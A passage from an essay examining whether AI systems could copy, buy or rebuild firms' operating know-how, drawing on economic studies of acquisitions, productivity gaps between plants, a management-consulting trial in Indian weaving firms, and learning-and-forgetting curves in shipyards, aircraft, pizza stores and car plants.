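A firm can get its second team by copying the first, but the first team still has to learn. Hanson's economy shortens this step by starting with scans of people at the peak of their careers, who bring their skills with them. An AI that had never worked in a furniture factory would need experience there. It might need far less than a person would, but some of the learning depends on the factory. If a new glue takes three months to fail, a thousand copies of the same inspector would still have to wait three months to see it fail. They could test a thousand glues at once if the firm had enough test benches.

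Copies also share blind spots. Two inspectors who each miss one defect in ten will together miss one in a hundred if their mistakes are independent, but still one in ten if they are copies that overlook the same defects. A bad habit in the original office would also turn up in all hundred offices. Caplan raises a version of this objection on Econlib, asking how innovation would fare if the innovators all descended from a few originals. Hanson expects good teams to mix different thinking styles and sources of information. A firm could do this by training several different models, but it would have to pay for training several times and teach the models to understand each other.

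Each copy on a team has its own working context, so what the buyer read this morning reaches the scheduler only if a message passes between them. Hanson also expects newly copied teams to develop distinct cultures quickly, which makes advice from other copies less useful. A firm can limit this divergence by using short-lived copies and deleting them after each task. In the economy Hanson describes, this cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the firm gives up the chance to learn from the work. He also expects emulated minds to become less flexible with experience, so that after a few centuries of subjective time even very skilled ones can no longer compete with younger ones. AI models may not lose flexibility in this way, but if they do, the team that knows the old plant best could be a poor choice for a different one.

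The largest gap in this case is that copying an AI does not copy anything outside the software. Talamàs separates AI that does mental work from the physical AI that would have to take over manual work nobody can write down, and a firm that duplicates the first does not get the second. Patel concedes that some assets would still protect a company. General Motors could hire Tesla's engineers, or clone workers with the same skills, and still lack Tesla's driving software and the millions of hours of driving behind it. A furniture maker also depends on things that copying software would not reproduce, such as a saw that pulls slightly to the left and an operator who allows for it. The hundredth planning office might start with a complete record of how to deal with one particular sawmill, but the people there would not know the new office and would already have sold their dry oak to the old one.

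## The case for taking over working firms, and what acquisitions show

A firm that copies its planning office a hundred times still needs a hundred factories to plan for. But working factories already exist, and companies buy and sell them all the time. This suggests a third view, that an AI could direct a working firm on behalf of its owners and would not have to rebuild its routines. Whoever owns or directs a working firm can use its routines without understanding them, because the staff preserve the routines by continuing to do their jobs.

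Much of Nelson and Winter's account supports this argument, though they did not make it. The organizations they describe are so large and complex that top managers can't direct or even observe many of the details. Nelson and Winter also write that organizations do a great deal they don't know how to do, by drawing on what other people and firms can do. A shareholder in a carmaker can profit from making cars without being able to change a tire. If the present owners don't understand the routine, a new owner probably wouldn't have to.

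They came close to asking the question in a footnote. They suggested that when a corporation has many widely separated plants, its memory may exist mainly in the plants, and asked how much difference it would then make to a plant if one very large corporation transferred it, as a functioning unit, to another. They thought the answer mattered for economic policy, but wrote that they had not pursued it. Economists have since followed thousands of plants through changes of owner. The results look quite different depending on whether the new owner wants to keep the firm doing the same work, improve that work, or turn the firm to a new product.

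### Keeping the same work going

Power plants come closest to the case in the footnote. In *Do Mergers and Acquisitions Improve Efficiency?*, Demirer and Karaduman (2024) used hourly records of physical productivity at US power plants and data on thousands of ownership changes. Acquired plants became 2 percent more efficient on average, starting five months after the sale. The gain was 5 percent when the plant's direct owner changed, but they found no significant difference when only the parent company changed. A plant can apparently move from one corporate group to another and run much as before, as one would expect if its know-how is in the plant.

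In *Evidence for the Effects of Mergers on Market Power and Efficiency*, Blonigen and Pierce found that mergers across a wide range of industries were associated with higher markups (the margin of price over cost), but found little evidence that they affected the productivity of individual plants. Nor did they find much sign that merged firms shifted production to their better plants or saved on administration. These results are discouraging for a buyer who hopes to improve a plant, but rather reassuring for one who only wants it to keep working, because productivity should have fallen if routines usually broke down when a plant changed hands.

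Most of these buyers were presumably companies with their own managers and experience, so the studies don't quite test what happens under an owner who knows nothing about the business. The power plants that got a new parent company but kept the same direct owner come closest to such a test.

### Improving the work

The most detailed evidence on improvement comes from Japan's cotton-spinning mills, which Braguinsky, Ohyama and colleagues (2015) followed from 1896 to 1920 in *Acquisitions, Productivity, and Profitability*. Firms made 73 acquisitions involving 95 plants, some of which changed hands more than once. Official yearbooks recorded how much yarn each mill spun, how many spindles and workers it used, and how many days it ran. The researchers could therefore measure output in yarn instead of money, so a merged firm that merely raised its prices would not look more productive.

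They calculated each mill's total factor productivity, which is output relative to a weighted combination of measured inputs. Leaving aside adjustments for the age of the machines and for recent expansion, the formula is

log(productivity) = log(yarn) − 0.74 × log(spindle-days) − 0.32 × log(worker-days).

A spindle-day is one spindle running for one day. A mill that is idle for a month uses fewer spindle-days and worker-days, so the formula measures how well it spins while running and doesn't count the idleness against it.

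Before the first sale, the spinning mills that firms would later buy were on average no less productive than those of their future buyers. The newer ones were more productive because they had better machines, but they were less profitable. In 1896 and 1897 these newer mills earned 16 percent on the capital their shareholders had paid in, against 27 percent at the future buyers' mills, and they ran for 23 fewer days a year.

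After a sale, a mill's productivity while running rose by about 4.5 percent in the first three years and by 13 percent in later years, compared with its level well before the sale. Its return on capital, which had averaged about 7 percent, rose by 6 percentage points and eventually by nearly 9, while prices hardly changed. If idle spindles and workers also count as inputs, the productivity gains are about 11 and 23 percent, so much of the improvement came from running the mills more of the time.

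Braguinsky and colleagues conclude that the acquiring firms coped better with swings in demand. When trade was slack, the big trading houses kept buying from spinners they knew, while other mills were left with unsold yarn and customers' unpaid bills. Unsold and unpaid-for yarn made up 7.8 percent of the acquired mills' output before acquisition and 3.2 percent in the three years after it. Mills whose boards or main shareholders included prominent traders had less of this trouble. The five most frequent acquirers all had such connections, and each also had a chief engineer with formal technical training. Only 14 such engineers were in charge of spinning operations in 1898.

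The new owners thus added to a spinning routine that already worked. An AI might match production to demand well, but it would still need the trading houses' trust. An owner who brought neither customers nor technical supervision could perhaps have kept a mill running as it was, but would have had no particular reason to expect these gains.

Buyers chose their mills rather than being assigned them at random, and Braguinsky and colleagues urge caution about cause and effect, although they found no obvious trend in the acquired mills' relative performance before the sales. The unsold mills that were scrapped were the least productive, with machines averaging nearly 12 years old. An AI that could afford only the firms nobody else wanted might do much worse than these buyers did.

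The power-plant study supports the same conclusion. Demirer and Karaduman think productive firms bought underperforming plants from less productive ones and raised them to the standard of their existing plants. In an earlier draft, from January 2024, they attributed the gains to cheap changes in how the plants operated rather than expensive new equipment. This looks a lot like replication. The buyer already ran good plants and could use them as templates, whereas an AI buying its first power plant would have nothing to compare it with. Even having a template doesn't guarantee success, as General Motors found at the plant it owned jointly with Toyota.

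### Turning the firm to a new product

Suppose the new owner of a furniture factory wants it to make wheelchairs. The buildings, the payroll office and some of the machines will carry over, and the staff already know each other. But the routine the owner bought is for making furniture. According to Nelson and Winter, before a complex new routine will run, people must learn the messages that coordinate it, may have to add skills to their repertoires, and need a first understanding of who gains and who loses under it. Much of what the first view calls rebuilding is this work. Nelson and Winter also think that an organization gives up flexibility to become very good at a few things.

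There is less evidence on this use of a firm, and most of it concerns small technology companies that large ones bought for their ability to invent. Puranam, Singh and Zollo (2006), in *Organizing for Innovation*, studied how soon such companies brought out new products after the sale. When the buyer merged the company into its own organization, new products became less likely if the company had not launched any before, and less likely for every acquired company immediately after the sale. These effects disappeared as the company's line of products developed. *Maximizing the benefit from technology-based acquisitions*, a Farrell Center research note for managers, recommends leaving the company alone until it has launched a product, and then merging it promptly rather than gradually.

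Buyers merge these companies despite the damage because they want to coordinate the acquired firms' work with their own. Merging can destroy the inventiveness that made a company worth buying, according to *Integrating Acquired Capabilities*, but it may still be necessary when the two firms' work is closely connected. It is less necessary when their people already have enough in common to coordinate without it. Puranam and Srikanth (2007) argue in *What they know vs. what they do* that merging helps the buyer use what the company already knows but makes it harder for the company to keep inventing.

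These companies' main business was invention, so the results are only indirect evidence about a furniture factory. They do suggest that an owner can't assume an acquired firm's abilities will carry over when it is told to make something different. An owner who doesn't intervene gets whatever new products the staff would have developed anyway, and those may not include wheelchairs.

### When the staff leave

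Workers at an acquired firm are free to leave. Kim (2020), in *Organizational Mismatch*, used US census data on 3,700 acquisitions of high-tech startups between 1990 and 2011. Kim compared 230,000 employees who came with the startups to 1.6 million people the same buyers hired in the ordinary way in the same year, matching the two groups on earnings, age and gender. The study left out founders, the earliest employees, and the roughly one in ten acquired workers who stayed with the buyer for less than two quarters. Of the remaining acquired workers, 34 percent left in the first year after the acquisition, compared with 12 percent of the ordinary hires. The gap had narrowed by the third year.

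Kim thinks the difference arises because ordinary hires chose their new employer, while most of a startup's staff have no say in who buys it. To test this, Kim scored each firm by how often people who left it went on to join startups, on the theory that high-scoring firms attract people who like working at startups. When the startup scored higher than its buyer, its staff were about 50 percent more likely to leave in the first year than other acquired workers. The same gap in scores had no significant effect on whether ordinary hires left. The data can't separate quitting from dismissal, which is a real weakness, although acquired workers who left were not noticeably more likely to end up unemployed than ordinary hires who left.

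An owner who wants the startup's routine should probably worry more about how many of its staff leave than about the gap between them and new hires. About four in ten had gone within roughly a year, counting the 10 percent who never properly joined and 34 percent of the other 90 percent. Some of them would have left even if nobody had bought the firm, but a comparison with new hires can't show how many.

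Losses on this scale do more harm to knowledge that people share than to knowledge that each person holds alone. The ten planners in the furniture office formed 45 pairs, each with its own understanding of what messages meant. If each planner has a 66 percent chance of staying, independently of the others, the chance that both members of a pair stay is 0.66 × 0.66 = 0.44. About 20 of the 45 pairs would then survive, compared with about 35 at the rate for ordinary hires.

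Acquired mills and power stations seem to hold up better than this. Cotton mills went on producing for years after a sale. Braguinsky and colleagues had 159 yearly records from the first three years and 280 from years four to ten. Acquired power plants increased their output and had fewer outages. Both studies measured efficiency, not survival, and a mill that closed would drop out of the later averages, so neither shows how often acquired plants keep running. But neither contains any sign that staff commonly halted a plant by walking out on a new owner.

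Startups are probably an extreme case. Their people are often the only asset worth buying, and the best-paid employees, who were especially likely to leave, tend to have other offers. In a spinning mill, more of the know-how is in the machines, and many workers do similar jobs, so the mill is used to replacing a worker who leaves. The mill owners may also have replaced many workers, which the headcounts in the yearbooks can't show.

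### Depending on the people who stay

How many people leave depends partly on what the owner does. In the published version of the research, *Startup Acquisitions as a Hiring Strategy*, Kim (2024) found a smaller gap in departures between acquired workers and ordinary hires among people with long service, in teams whose founders stayed, and in startups that the buyer kept separate. Power plants improved when a new direct owner took charge, but startup staff were more likely to stay when the buyer left the organization alone. An owner who steps in to raise output may therefore lose some of the people who produce it. Staff can also stay but do less if a new owner unknowingly upsets the truce on which the routine rests.

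An owner who doesn't understand the routine may not know which employees it depends on. In Nelson and Winter's examples, one employee may be the only person who knows what to do when a certain machine vibrates too much, or which pastimes the important customers enjoy. If that employee leaves without warning, the successor has to rely partly on advice from colleagues, who may use the chance to redefine the job to suit themselves.

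Slower damage is even harder to notice. If pay falls behind what other firms offer, the quality of the staff may decline so gradually that nobody connects the decline to pay. Nelson and Winter add that organizations are easy to cheat when they lack even the basics of the ability they are trying to acquire. An AI that knew a lot about furniture in general would have some protection against being cheated, but a seller would still know more about the particular factory.

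Buyers of startups can keep employees for a while, commonly by offering shares that they earn over three or four years and contracts that forbid them to work for a competitor. But *The Challenge of Retaining Startup Talent After an Acquisition* (Kim, 2024) reports that many of those who leave start new companies, some of which compete directly with the buyer.

The more lasting remedy is for the owner to learn the routine. The argument that an AI would have to rebuild the routine depended on the AI having no working example and no help from the people who run it. An owner has the example, and can record the work, put a trainee beside each employee and try out one replacement at a time while the factory keeps selling furniture. If the trainee is software, the owner could later copy it to other plants. But the owner still has to get the employees' help, and those with the best offers elsewhere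 could leave before the training is finished.

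## Whether productivity gaps between firms reflect know-how

The buyers of Japanese cotton mills and American power plants could improve what they bought because other firms were already getting more out of similar plants. Wide gaps in output are common among firms that make the same product with the same amounts of labor and machinery, and the leaders tend to stay ahead from one year to the next. If know-how passed easily between firms, the laggards would presumably copy the leaders and catch up. The gaps may therefore partly reflect know-how that firms can't copy, but they don't measure it reliably, because firms also differ in measured output for reasons unrelated to what they know.

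### How large the gaps are and how long they last

Output per worker is a poor guide to how well a plant works, because a plant can raise it simply by installing more machines. Economists therefore prefer total factor productivity, the measure behind the cotton-mill results. In its simplest version the formula is

A = Y / (K^a L^(1−a)),

where Y is output, K is capital, L is labor and a is the weight on capital, often set at capital's share of total costs.

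Take two chair factories, with a equal to one third. The first has 27 workers and $800,000 of machinery, and makes 36,000 chairs a year. The second has 8 workers and $2.7 million of machinery, and makes 12,000. The second makes more chairs per worker, 1,500 against 1,333. But if Y counts thousands of chairs and K counts hundreds of thousands of dollars, then

first factory: A = 36 / (8^(1/3) × 27^(2/3)) = 36 / (2 × 9) = 2

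second factory: A = 12 / (27^(1/3) × 8^(2/3)) = 12 / (3 × 4) = 1.

The first factory gets twice as much out of its inputs. The formula does not explain why, because A is whatever the measured inputs leave unexplained. In *What Determines Productivity?* (2010), the economist Chad Syverson calls it "in some ways a measure of our ignorance".

Syverson found that in the average narrowly defined US manufacturing industry, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. Saw-blade making is an example of such an industry, given by Syverson (2012) in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*.

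Official figures also show large gaps. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *New Product Helps Us Understand Economic Performance By Industry* (2019), plants at the 75th percentile earned about 150 percent more revenue per hour of work in 2015 than plants at the 25th, although this measure does not account for differences in machinery. The series now covers manufacturing up to 2021 and retail up to 2017, according to the Bureau's *Retail Sector Dispersion Statistics on Productivity (DiSP) Released*, so even the newest figures predate the recent spread of AI at work.

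The gaps are wider in poorer countries. *Misallocation and Manufacturing TFP in China and India* (Hsieh and Klenow, 2008) puts the ratio between the 90th and 10th percentiles of productivity at 5.0 in India, 4.9 in China and 3.3 in the United States. Its US figure is well above Syverson's, so the comparison between countries is more useful than the individual numbers. The Chinese survey left out small private firms, so the true Chinese gap may be wider.

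A plant's productivity lead over its competitors fades gradually. Syverson reports that 60 to 80 percent of it typically remains after one year. At that rate, between 8 and 33 percent would remain after five years, which is little for knowledge that competitors supposedly can't copy. But part of the gap probably lasts much longer than this rate implies, because a single year's lead includes luck, such as an unusually large order, along with lasting differences. Klenow (2022), in an overview of the research, lists the persistence of much of the productivity spread as an established fact.

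### Other explanations for the gaps

Most surveys of plants record revenue rather than the quantity of goods. If one chair factory made half as many chairs as another from the same inputs, but could charge twice as much for the same chairs because it had no local competitor, the two would look equally productive. Economists call the measure based on revenue "revenue productivity" and the one based on quantities "physical productivity", and only physical productivity has much to do with know-how.

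Hsieh and Klenow attribute gaps in revenue productivity to distortions in how labor and capital are allocated, not to know-how. They imagine two firms with identical technology, one of which has political connections and can borrow cheaply. The connected firm will keep adding machines long after the other would have stopped, so it will earn less from each. Its revenue productivity will be lower even though both firms have the same know-how. Without such distortions, they argue, revenue productivity would be equal across an industry even if some plants were physically much more productive than others. The better plants would expand, and their prices would fall until extra labor and capital earned no more there than elsewhere.

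On this reading, the gaps indicate that capital and labor are in the wrong plants. Hsieh and Klenow calculate that if China and India allocated them as efficiently as the United States does, total factor productivity in manufacturing would rise by 30 to 50 percent in China and 40 to 60 percent in India. So the fivefold gaps, though striking, are poor evidence about know-how.

Prices can't explain the whole productivity gap, because it also appears in goods so uniform that a plant has little room to charge more for better quality. *Does Management Matter?* (Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, 2011) cites US research in which plants at the 90th percentile were twice as productive as those at the 10th in industries such as cement, block ice, white pan bread and oak flooring. Syverson adds that efficient producers tend to charge less, so revenue figures usually understate how much plants differ in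 physical productivity.

Some of the measured spread may come from bad data. Rotemberg and White (2017) discuss how errors in the records can look like real differences between plants, which would make plants seem more unequal in a country with worse records. When Hsieh and Klenow tested for this by discarding more of the extreme values, the estimated gain from removing all the gaps in revenue productivity fell from 128 to 106 percent in India and from 87 to 69 percent in China. They also found that state-owned plants in China had 41 percent lower revenue productivity than private ones, a pattern that random errors would not produce. These tests make it unlikely that the gaps are mostly error, but gaps caused by subsidies to state-owned plants don't reflect differences in know-how either.

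Better workers explain little of the productivity gap between firms. Syverson describes a Danish study that adjusted for workers' education, experience, gender and time in the industry. The adjustment reduced the ratio of 90th to 10th percentile productivity only from 3.74 to 3.36.

Better machines could matter much more. The usual measures of capital miss much of the improvement from one generation of equipment to the next, which researchers have estimated at 5 to 17 percent a year. Suppose two plants have machinery with the same measured value, but one plant's machines are ten years newer. With a weight of one third on capital, the newer machines alone would make that plant look 18 to 69 percent more productive. A newcomer could close this part of the gap by buying newer machines, though it might have the same trouble getting them to work as the Hungarian lamp makers did.

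Management is harder to classify, because it is itself a kind of know-how. Syverson reviews a survey of more than 700 firms in the United States, Britain, France and Germany, in which interviewers scored each firm on 18 management practices. Scoring at the 75th percentile rather than the 25th was associated with 3.2 to 7.5 percent higher productivity, roughly a tenth to a quarter of the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles of productivity. *What Drives Differences in Management Practices* (2019) mentions some reasons economists have suggested why good practices might not spread. These include relational contracts, which are informal agreements that people keep because they expect to go on working together, and complementarity, where a practice is worth more if the firm has also adopted certain others. In either case, a firm could know what its competitor does and still not benefit from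 copying it.

Weak competition helps explain why productivity gaps survive. In Syverson's model, firms that can't cover their costs leave. But efficient firms don't take over the whole market, because their costs rise as they grow or some customers prefer a different product. Mediocre firms can therefore stay in business for years without learning anything.

Klenow also notes that in US manufacturing, much of the variation in value added per unit of capital is between plants of the same firm. Those plants have the same owner, who presumably wants all of them to do well and can send people from one to another. The figures alone don't show whether know-how is difficult to move even inside a firm, as Nelson and Winter would expect, or whether a large part of the variation comes from something other than know-how.

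### Free consulting for Indian textile plants

A more direct test is to teach some firms what they seem to be missing and see whether they catch up. Bloom and colleagues did this with weaving firms near Mumbai. They approached 66 firms, and 17 accepted free help from a large international consulting company. These were family-owned businesses with about 270 employees on average, and most had been weaving cotton cloth for about 20 years.

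The researchers randomly assigned 14 of the firms' plants to the full program and 6 to a control group. Consultants spent a month studying each of the 20 plants and gave its managers a detailed analysis. They then stayed another four months in the 14 treatment plants to help introduce as many as possible of 38 standard practices, such as maintaining the looms regularly, labeling the yarn and reviewing defects every day. On average, these plants went from using 26 percent of the practices to 63 percent.

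Defects fell by about half and output rose by 9.4 percent, according to *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specializes in randomized trials. The published version of *Does Management Matter?* reports that productivity rose by 17 percent in the first year, up from an estimate of 11 percent in the 2011 draft. Within three years, the treated firms had also opened more plants than the others. J-PAL reports an estimated profit gain of $325,000 per plant per year. The consulting would have cost a firm about $250,000 at market rates, so it could have paid for itself within a year.

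The sample is small, and three quarters of the firms the researchers approached did not take part. The consultants collected the data used to judge their own work, although much of it came straight from machine logs and the researchers visited regularly to check it. Extra attention probably doesn't explain the gains, because the control plants had consultants on site too and didn't know they were the control group.

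The gain is also small compared with the gaps between firms. A plant would need about ten successive improvements of 17 percent to move from the bottom to the top of a fivefold range. The consultants improved a routine that was already running and never had to teach anyone to weave, so the experiment is good evidence about what badly run firms lack but weak evidence about what a newcomer with no weavers would have to learn.

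### Why the firms had not adopted the practices

Every two months the consultants recorded why each plant wasn't using each missing practice. At the start, the managers had never heard of about 15 percent of the practices. They knew of another 45 percent or so but wrongly believed that those practices wouldn't pay. Many owners said their quality was already as good as that of other local firms. This was often true, but quality at all the local firms was poor by international standards. J-PAL calls this evidence on the firms' reasons speculative, since it rests on the consultants' judgment, but it fits a broader review of research by PEDL (2017), which found that managers often don't know how well their firm is managed.

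Little of this knowledge was tacit. Anyone could have written down the 38 practices, and they had been standard in Europe, Japan and the United States for decades. This counts against the strongest version of the claim that know-how can't leave the firms that have it. The practices had already spread widely, but the Mumbai firms either hadn't noticed them or didn't believe they would help.

But describing the practices well wasn't enough to get firms to use them. Control plants, which received the analysis without the four months of help, increased their use of the practices by only 12 percentage points, against 38 in the treatment plants, and they mostly left out the more complex ones. Trust explains part of the difference. Skeptical owners would try preventive maintenance on a few looms and extend it to the rest once they saw it work. Another part is closer to Nelson and Winter's idea of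 a routine. Before the experiment, 93 percent of the treatment plants recorded defects, but only 29 percent looked at the records daily or by type of defect, and none had a standard way of acting on them or anyone assigned to do so. The consultants sat in on the new daily meetings for the first few weeks and adjusted them until the managers could run them alone.

Competition put little pressure on firms to improve their management. A 50 percent tariff kept out foreign cloth, and owners trusted only relatives with important decisions, partly because the courts were slow to punish theft. A firm's size therefore depended more on how many brothers and sons the director had than on how well the firm was run. The best-managed firm in the sample had just one large plant, mainly because its owner had no brothers or sons to run another.

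### What remained nine years later

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues returned to the firms nine years after the experiment (*Do Management Interventions Last?*, 2020). The treatment plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted, but still used many more than the control plants. Many practices had spread to other plants of the same firm, but few had spread between firms. Even when a practice is simple enough to put in a manual, a competitor lacks the template and the reason to copy it that an owner gets from seeing it work in their own plant.

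Two of the most common reasons for dropping a practice were that managers had left and that directors had too little time. So even teachable knowledge depended on particular people to keep it in use, as Nelson and Winter's account of remembering by doing would predict. An AI in charge of such a plant would probably know all 38 practices from its training, and it would have time to check the defect records every day. It would find it harder to persuade a skeptical owner to let it try, which took the consultants months in the plant.

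## How factories and shops learn, share and forget

The Mumbai weaving plants gained useful practices and later lost some of them. Researchers have tried to measure how fast organizations gain and lose know-how, mostly in places that make the same thing repeatedly, such as shipyards and pizza stores. If know-how fades quickly, a company that stops making something soon has to relearn it, almost as an outsider would. Much of the know-how must be held outside the workers' heads if it lasts even when those workers change.

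### The learning curve

In 1936 T. P. Wright, an engineer at the aircraft maker Curtiss-Wright, published graphs of the cost of airplanes against the number already built. On logarithmic scales, the points lay close to a straight line. Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, give the relationship for airframes as

C_n = C_1 × n^(−a),

where C_1 is the labor cost of the first airframe, C_n is the labor cost of the nth, and the constant a sets how fast costs fall. Each doubling of the number built cuts the cost by the same percentage. If a is 0.32, the cut is about 20 percent, so if the first airframe takes 1,000 hours, the second takes 800, the fourth 640 and the eighth 512. The hundredth takes about 230 hours, and the company must build another hundred to save 45 more.

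Researchers have since found curves of this shape for many products, firms and countries, although the rate of learning varies a lot. Levitt and March report that in most studies, cumulative output had more effect on costs than the scale of production, changes in technology, the passage of time or the experience of individual workers. The comparison with individual experience suggests that the organization learns something beyond what each worker picks up through practice.

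But a falling cost curve doesn't prove that anyone learned anything. By the time a company has built its hundredth airplane, it has probably also bought better machines and found better suppliers. Wright knew this. *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* (Thompson, 2012) points out that he was careful not to call his result a learning curve and that he offered three explanations for it.

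### Adding forgetting to the curve

In Wright's formula, an airplane built ten years ago counts for as much as one built last week. To allow for forgetting, researchers replace the number built, n, with a stock of knowledge, K, that shrinks unless production keeps refilling it:

K_t = λ × K_(t−1) + q_t.

Here q_t is this month's output and λ is the fraction of last month's knowledge that the organization retains. If production stops, the stock of knowledge falls to λ^12 times its starting level after twelve months. An organization that retains 75 percent a month has about 3 percent left after a year, while one that retains 96 percent has about 61 percent left.

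Hours per airframe rise by less than the loss of knowledge might suggest, since the curve is flat for an experienced producer. With the 20 percent curve from the example above, the effects are:

| Knowledge retained each month | Left after a year without production | Rise in hours per airframe after a three-month stop | Rise after a one-year stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3% | 32% | 204% |
| 96% | 61% | 4% | 17% |

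Forgetting also limits how much a company can learn at a steady rate of output. If output is the same every month, K levels off at q/(1 − λ), where each month's new knowledge replaces what the company loses. This limit is 25 months' worth of output at 96 percent retention, but only four months' worth at 75 percent, so a company with the lower rate gets nearly all the benefit of experience in its first year.

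Researchers can't observe K directly, so they look for the value of λ that best fits records of output and labor hours. Anything that makes work less efficient during or after a slow period can therefore look like forgetting, even if everyone remembers the job. Because K is a single number for the whole plant, estimating λ also doesn't show where the knowledge was.

### Liberty ships

The best-known estimate of rapid forgetting comes from the Liberty ships, standard cargo vessels that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) used monthly records from more than a dozen yards to relate the tonnage each yard built to its labor hours, building berths and stock of knowledge. They estimated that the yards retained about 75 percent of their knowledge from one month to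 the next. At that rate, about 3 percent of a given month's knowledge would remain a year later.

They also found that yards that started later were more productive from the beginning than the earliest yards had been. The later yards presumably benefited from the earlier ones' experience, perhaps through better plans or experienced staff. Once a yard was running, though, it didn't seem to benefit from what the others were learning. Hiring and departures did not explain the yards' productivity, which counts somewhat against the idea that the lost knowledge had left with the workers.

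The loss may not have happened. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, Thompson (2007) used new data from original records in the National Archives and found much lower rates of forgetting, which "may well be zero". The richer records also let Thompson account for changes in the mix of ships. When a yard gives some of its berths to a different kind of vessel, it delivers fewer ordinary Liberty ships for its labor, and in cruder records its workers appear to have become less productive. Because the effect shrinks so much with better data, the 75 percent figure is a poor guide to how organizations in general forget.

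Thompson (1997) had already questioned how much the yards had learned in a draft paper, *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, which examined Calship, one of the largest yards. Output per worker there had risen impressively, but equipment per worker had also increased, and quality had declined, as measured by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. Thompson found that these changes, together with new production methods, left almost nothing for learning by doing to explain. Thompson's later published work is more moderate, but part of the learning curve clearly came from spending more on equipment and lowering quality.

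Some of the time reflected in the Liberty curve went into installing equipment, which weakens both sides of the argument about how fast an AI could relearn production. Skeptics can't read the curve as the time that people needed to build up tacit knowledge, and optimists can't assume that a faster learner would have moved down it much sooner.

### The Lockheed L-1011

Aircraft makers offer a better test, because they often have to slow production sharply when orders fall. In *Learning and Forgetting*, Benkard (2000) studied the Lockheed L-1011 TriStar, a wide-body passenger jet. Lockheed built 250 of them between the early 1970s and the mid-1980s. The labor needed per plane fell at first, as expected, but rose again after orders slumped in the mid-1970s. Wright's formula can't produce this rise, because the number of planes already built never goes down.

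Benkard estimated that Lockheed retained about 96 percent of its knowledge each month, or 61 percent over a year. Layoffs are a plausible cause, since they remove some workers and push others into jobs they don't know. Lockheed also introduced a shorter version of the plane, and experience with the original only partly carried over to it. Some of the knowledge that looks lost may therefore have no longer applied to the product.

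*Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement 2011), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, describes how the economists Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski challenged this result. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had analyzed costs at the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s, so they knew what happened on an assembly line when production slowed. The three first looked at strikes at Lockheed and on McDonnell Douglas's MD-80 line. During a strike, assembly workers may lose some skill, while the supervisors and managers who replace them stay in practice. Costs rose slightly around the time of each strike and soon returned to normal. The economists interpreted this as a little forgetting by individuals, with no sign of forgetting by the organization.

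They then built a production model that included strikes, parts shortages, and existing aircraft grounded for maintenance. Grounded planes affect the factory because an airline may demand that the manufacturer take replacement parts from unfinished aircraft. The model tracked the MD-80's costs closely, including a period when costs rose as production increased. For the L-1011, the economists had no data on parts shortages and used a stand-in. Forgetting again mattered much less once they included the other causes.

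The strikes are strong evidence that Benkard's estimate is too high, but they are less convincing as evidence about long slumps. Strikers expect to return to their old jobs, and the managers who know the routine are still at the plant. A company that lays off thousands of people for several years may lose both the workers and the supervisors who could have retrained them.

### Pizza stores with different owners

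Darr, Argote and Epple (1995), in *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations*, used weekly data to follow 36 pizza stores in southwestern Pennsylvania for a year and a half. The stores belonged to the same franchise chain but had ten different owners. As a store made more pizzas, the cost of making each one fell significantly. Darr and colleagues estimated that a store retained about 83 percent of what it had learned from one week to the next, so a store that stopped production would lose roughly half of that knowledge in a month.

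A store's costs fell when other stores with the same owner gained experience, but experience at stores with other owners had no measurable effect, even though those stores sold the same pizzas under the same name.

All 36 stores presumably had the chain's recipes and standard instructions, so stores under one owner were probably sharing knowledge that these didn't cover. An owner can move a good manager to another store, call a meeting, or telephone to pass on a trick that reduces waste. Owners also have much more reason to help their own stores than anyone else's. The study can't separate these explanations, because stores with different owners lack both the contact and the motive. But it shows that even a simple business with a detailed recipe learns things that don't spread through the chain automatically.

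The weekly loss is harder to interpret. Stores like these tend to have high staff turnover, which could explain rapid forgetting, but unit costs also depend on how busy a store is and whether it has too many staff on a slow night. The disputes over ships and aircraft are another reason not to treat the exact rate as settled. The difference between owners is stronger evidence, because there is no obvious reason a general problem with measuring costs would depend on who owns a store.

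### A second shift at a car plant

Researchers can find out where know-how is by changing the workers and leaving everything else in place. Factories do this whenever they add a shift. The day and evening crews use the same machines, so both have access to know-how built into the machines, but the evening crew works without the day workers' skills. *Organizational Learning Curves* (Epple, Argote and Devadas, 1991) adapted the learning curve to test whether know-how is built into an organization's technology. *An empirical investigation of the microstructure of knowledge acquisition and transfer* (Epple, Argote and Murphy, 1996) applied the idea to a manufacturing plant that introduced a second shift, and found that much of what the plant had learned with one shift carried over quickly to two.

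*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2013) is the most detailed study of this kind. (This Levitt is the economist Steven Levitt, not March's co-author.) It uses records from a major carmaker's assembly plant, covering about 190,000 cars over a production year. The plant logged defects at hundreds of processes along the line, so the researchers could track learning at each process as well as in the plant as a whole.

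The plant began the year building newly redesigned cars, and at first it made many mistakes. Average defects per car fell by roughly 70 percent in the first eight weeks and much more slowly after that. The plant ran a single shift in the early weeks and then added a second, whose workers had not been through the difficult start. The second crew quickly reached the first crew's defect rate. If most of the learning had been held by the first crew's workers, the second crew should have started with many defects and improved at a similar pace.

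Other patterns in the records are consistent with this. Processes that caused many defects on one shift tended to cause many on the other, as one would expect if the problem was in the task or the equipment. Defects were only slightly higher in weeks when more workers were absent. Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of the knowledge passed through the plant's workers, but that they did not retain most of it.

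Workers could be essential to learning at the plant without holding the resulting knowledge themselves. Suppose a door seal keeps coming loose. A day-shift worker notices, an inspector logs the defect, and an engineer orders a stiffer clip. The evening worker who fits the new clip gets a sound door without hearing of the problem. Levitt and colleagues think their results fit the plant's systems for measuring and improving its work, which turned what workers noticed into changes like this.

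This is encouraging for an owner worried about losing staff. Someone who bought the plant would get the clip along with the building, and might be able to replace much of the workforce without starting the learning curve again. An outsider who bought only the same model of machine would lack a year's worth of small adjustments, many of which no one may have explained. Chip makers face this problem on a larger scale, and Intel has dealt with it by copying its working factories in great detail.

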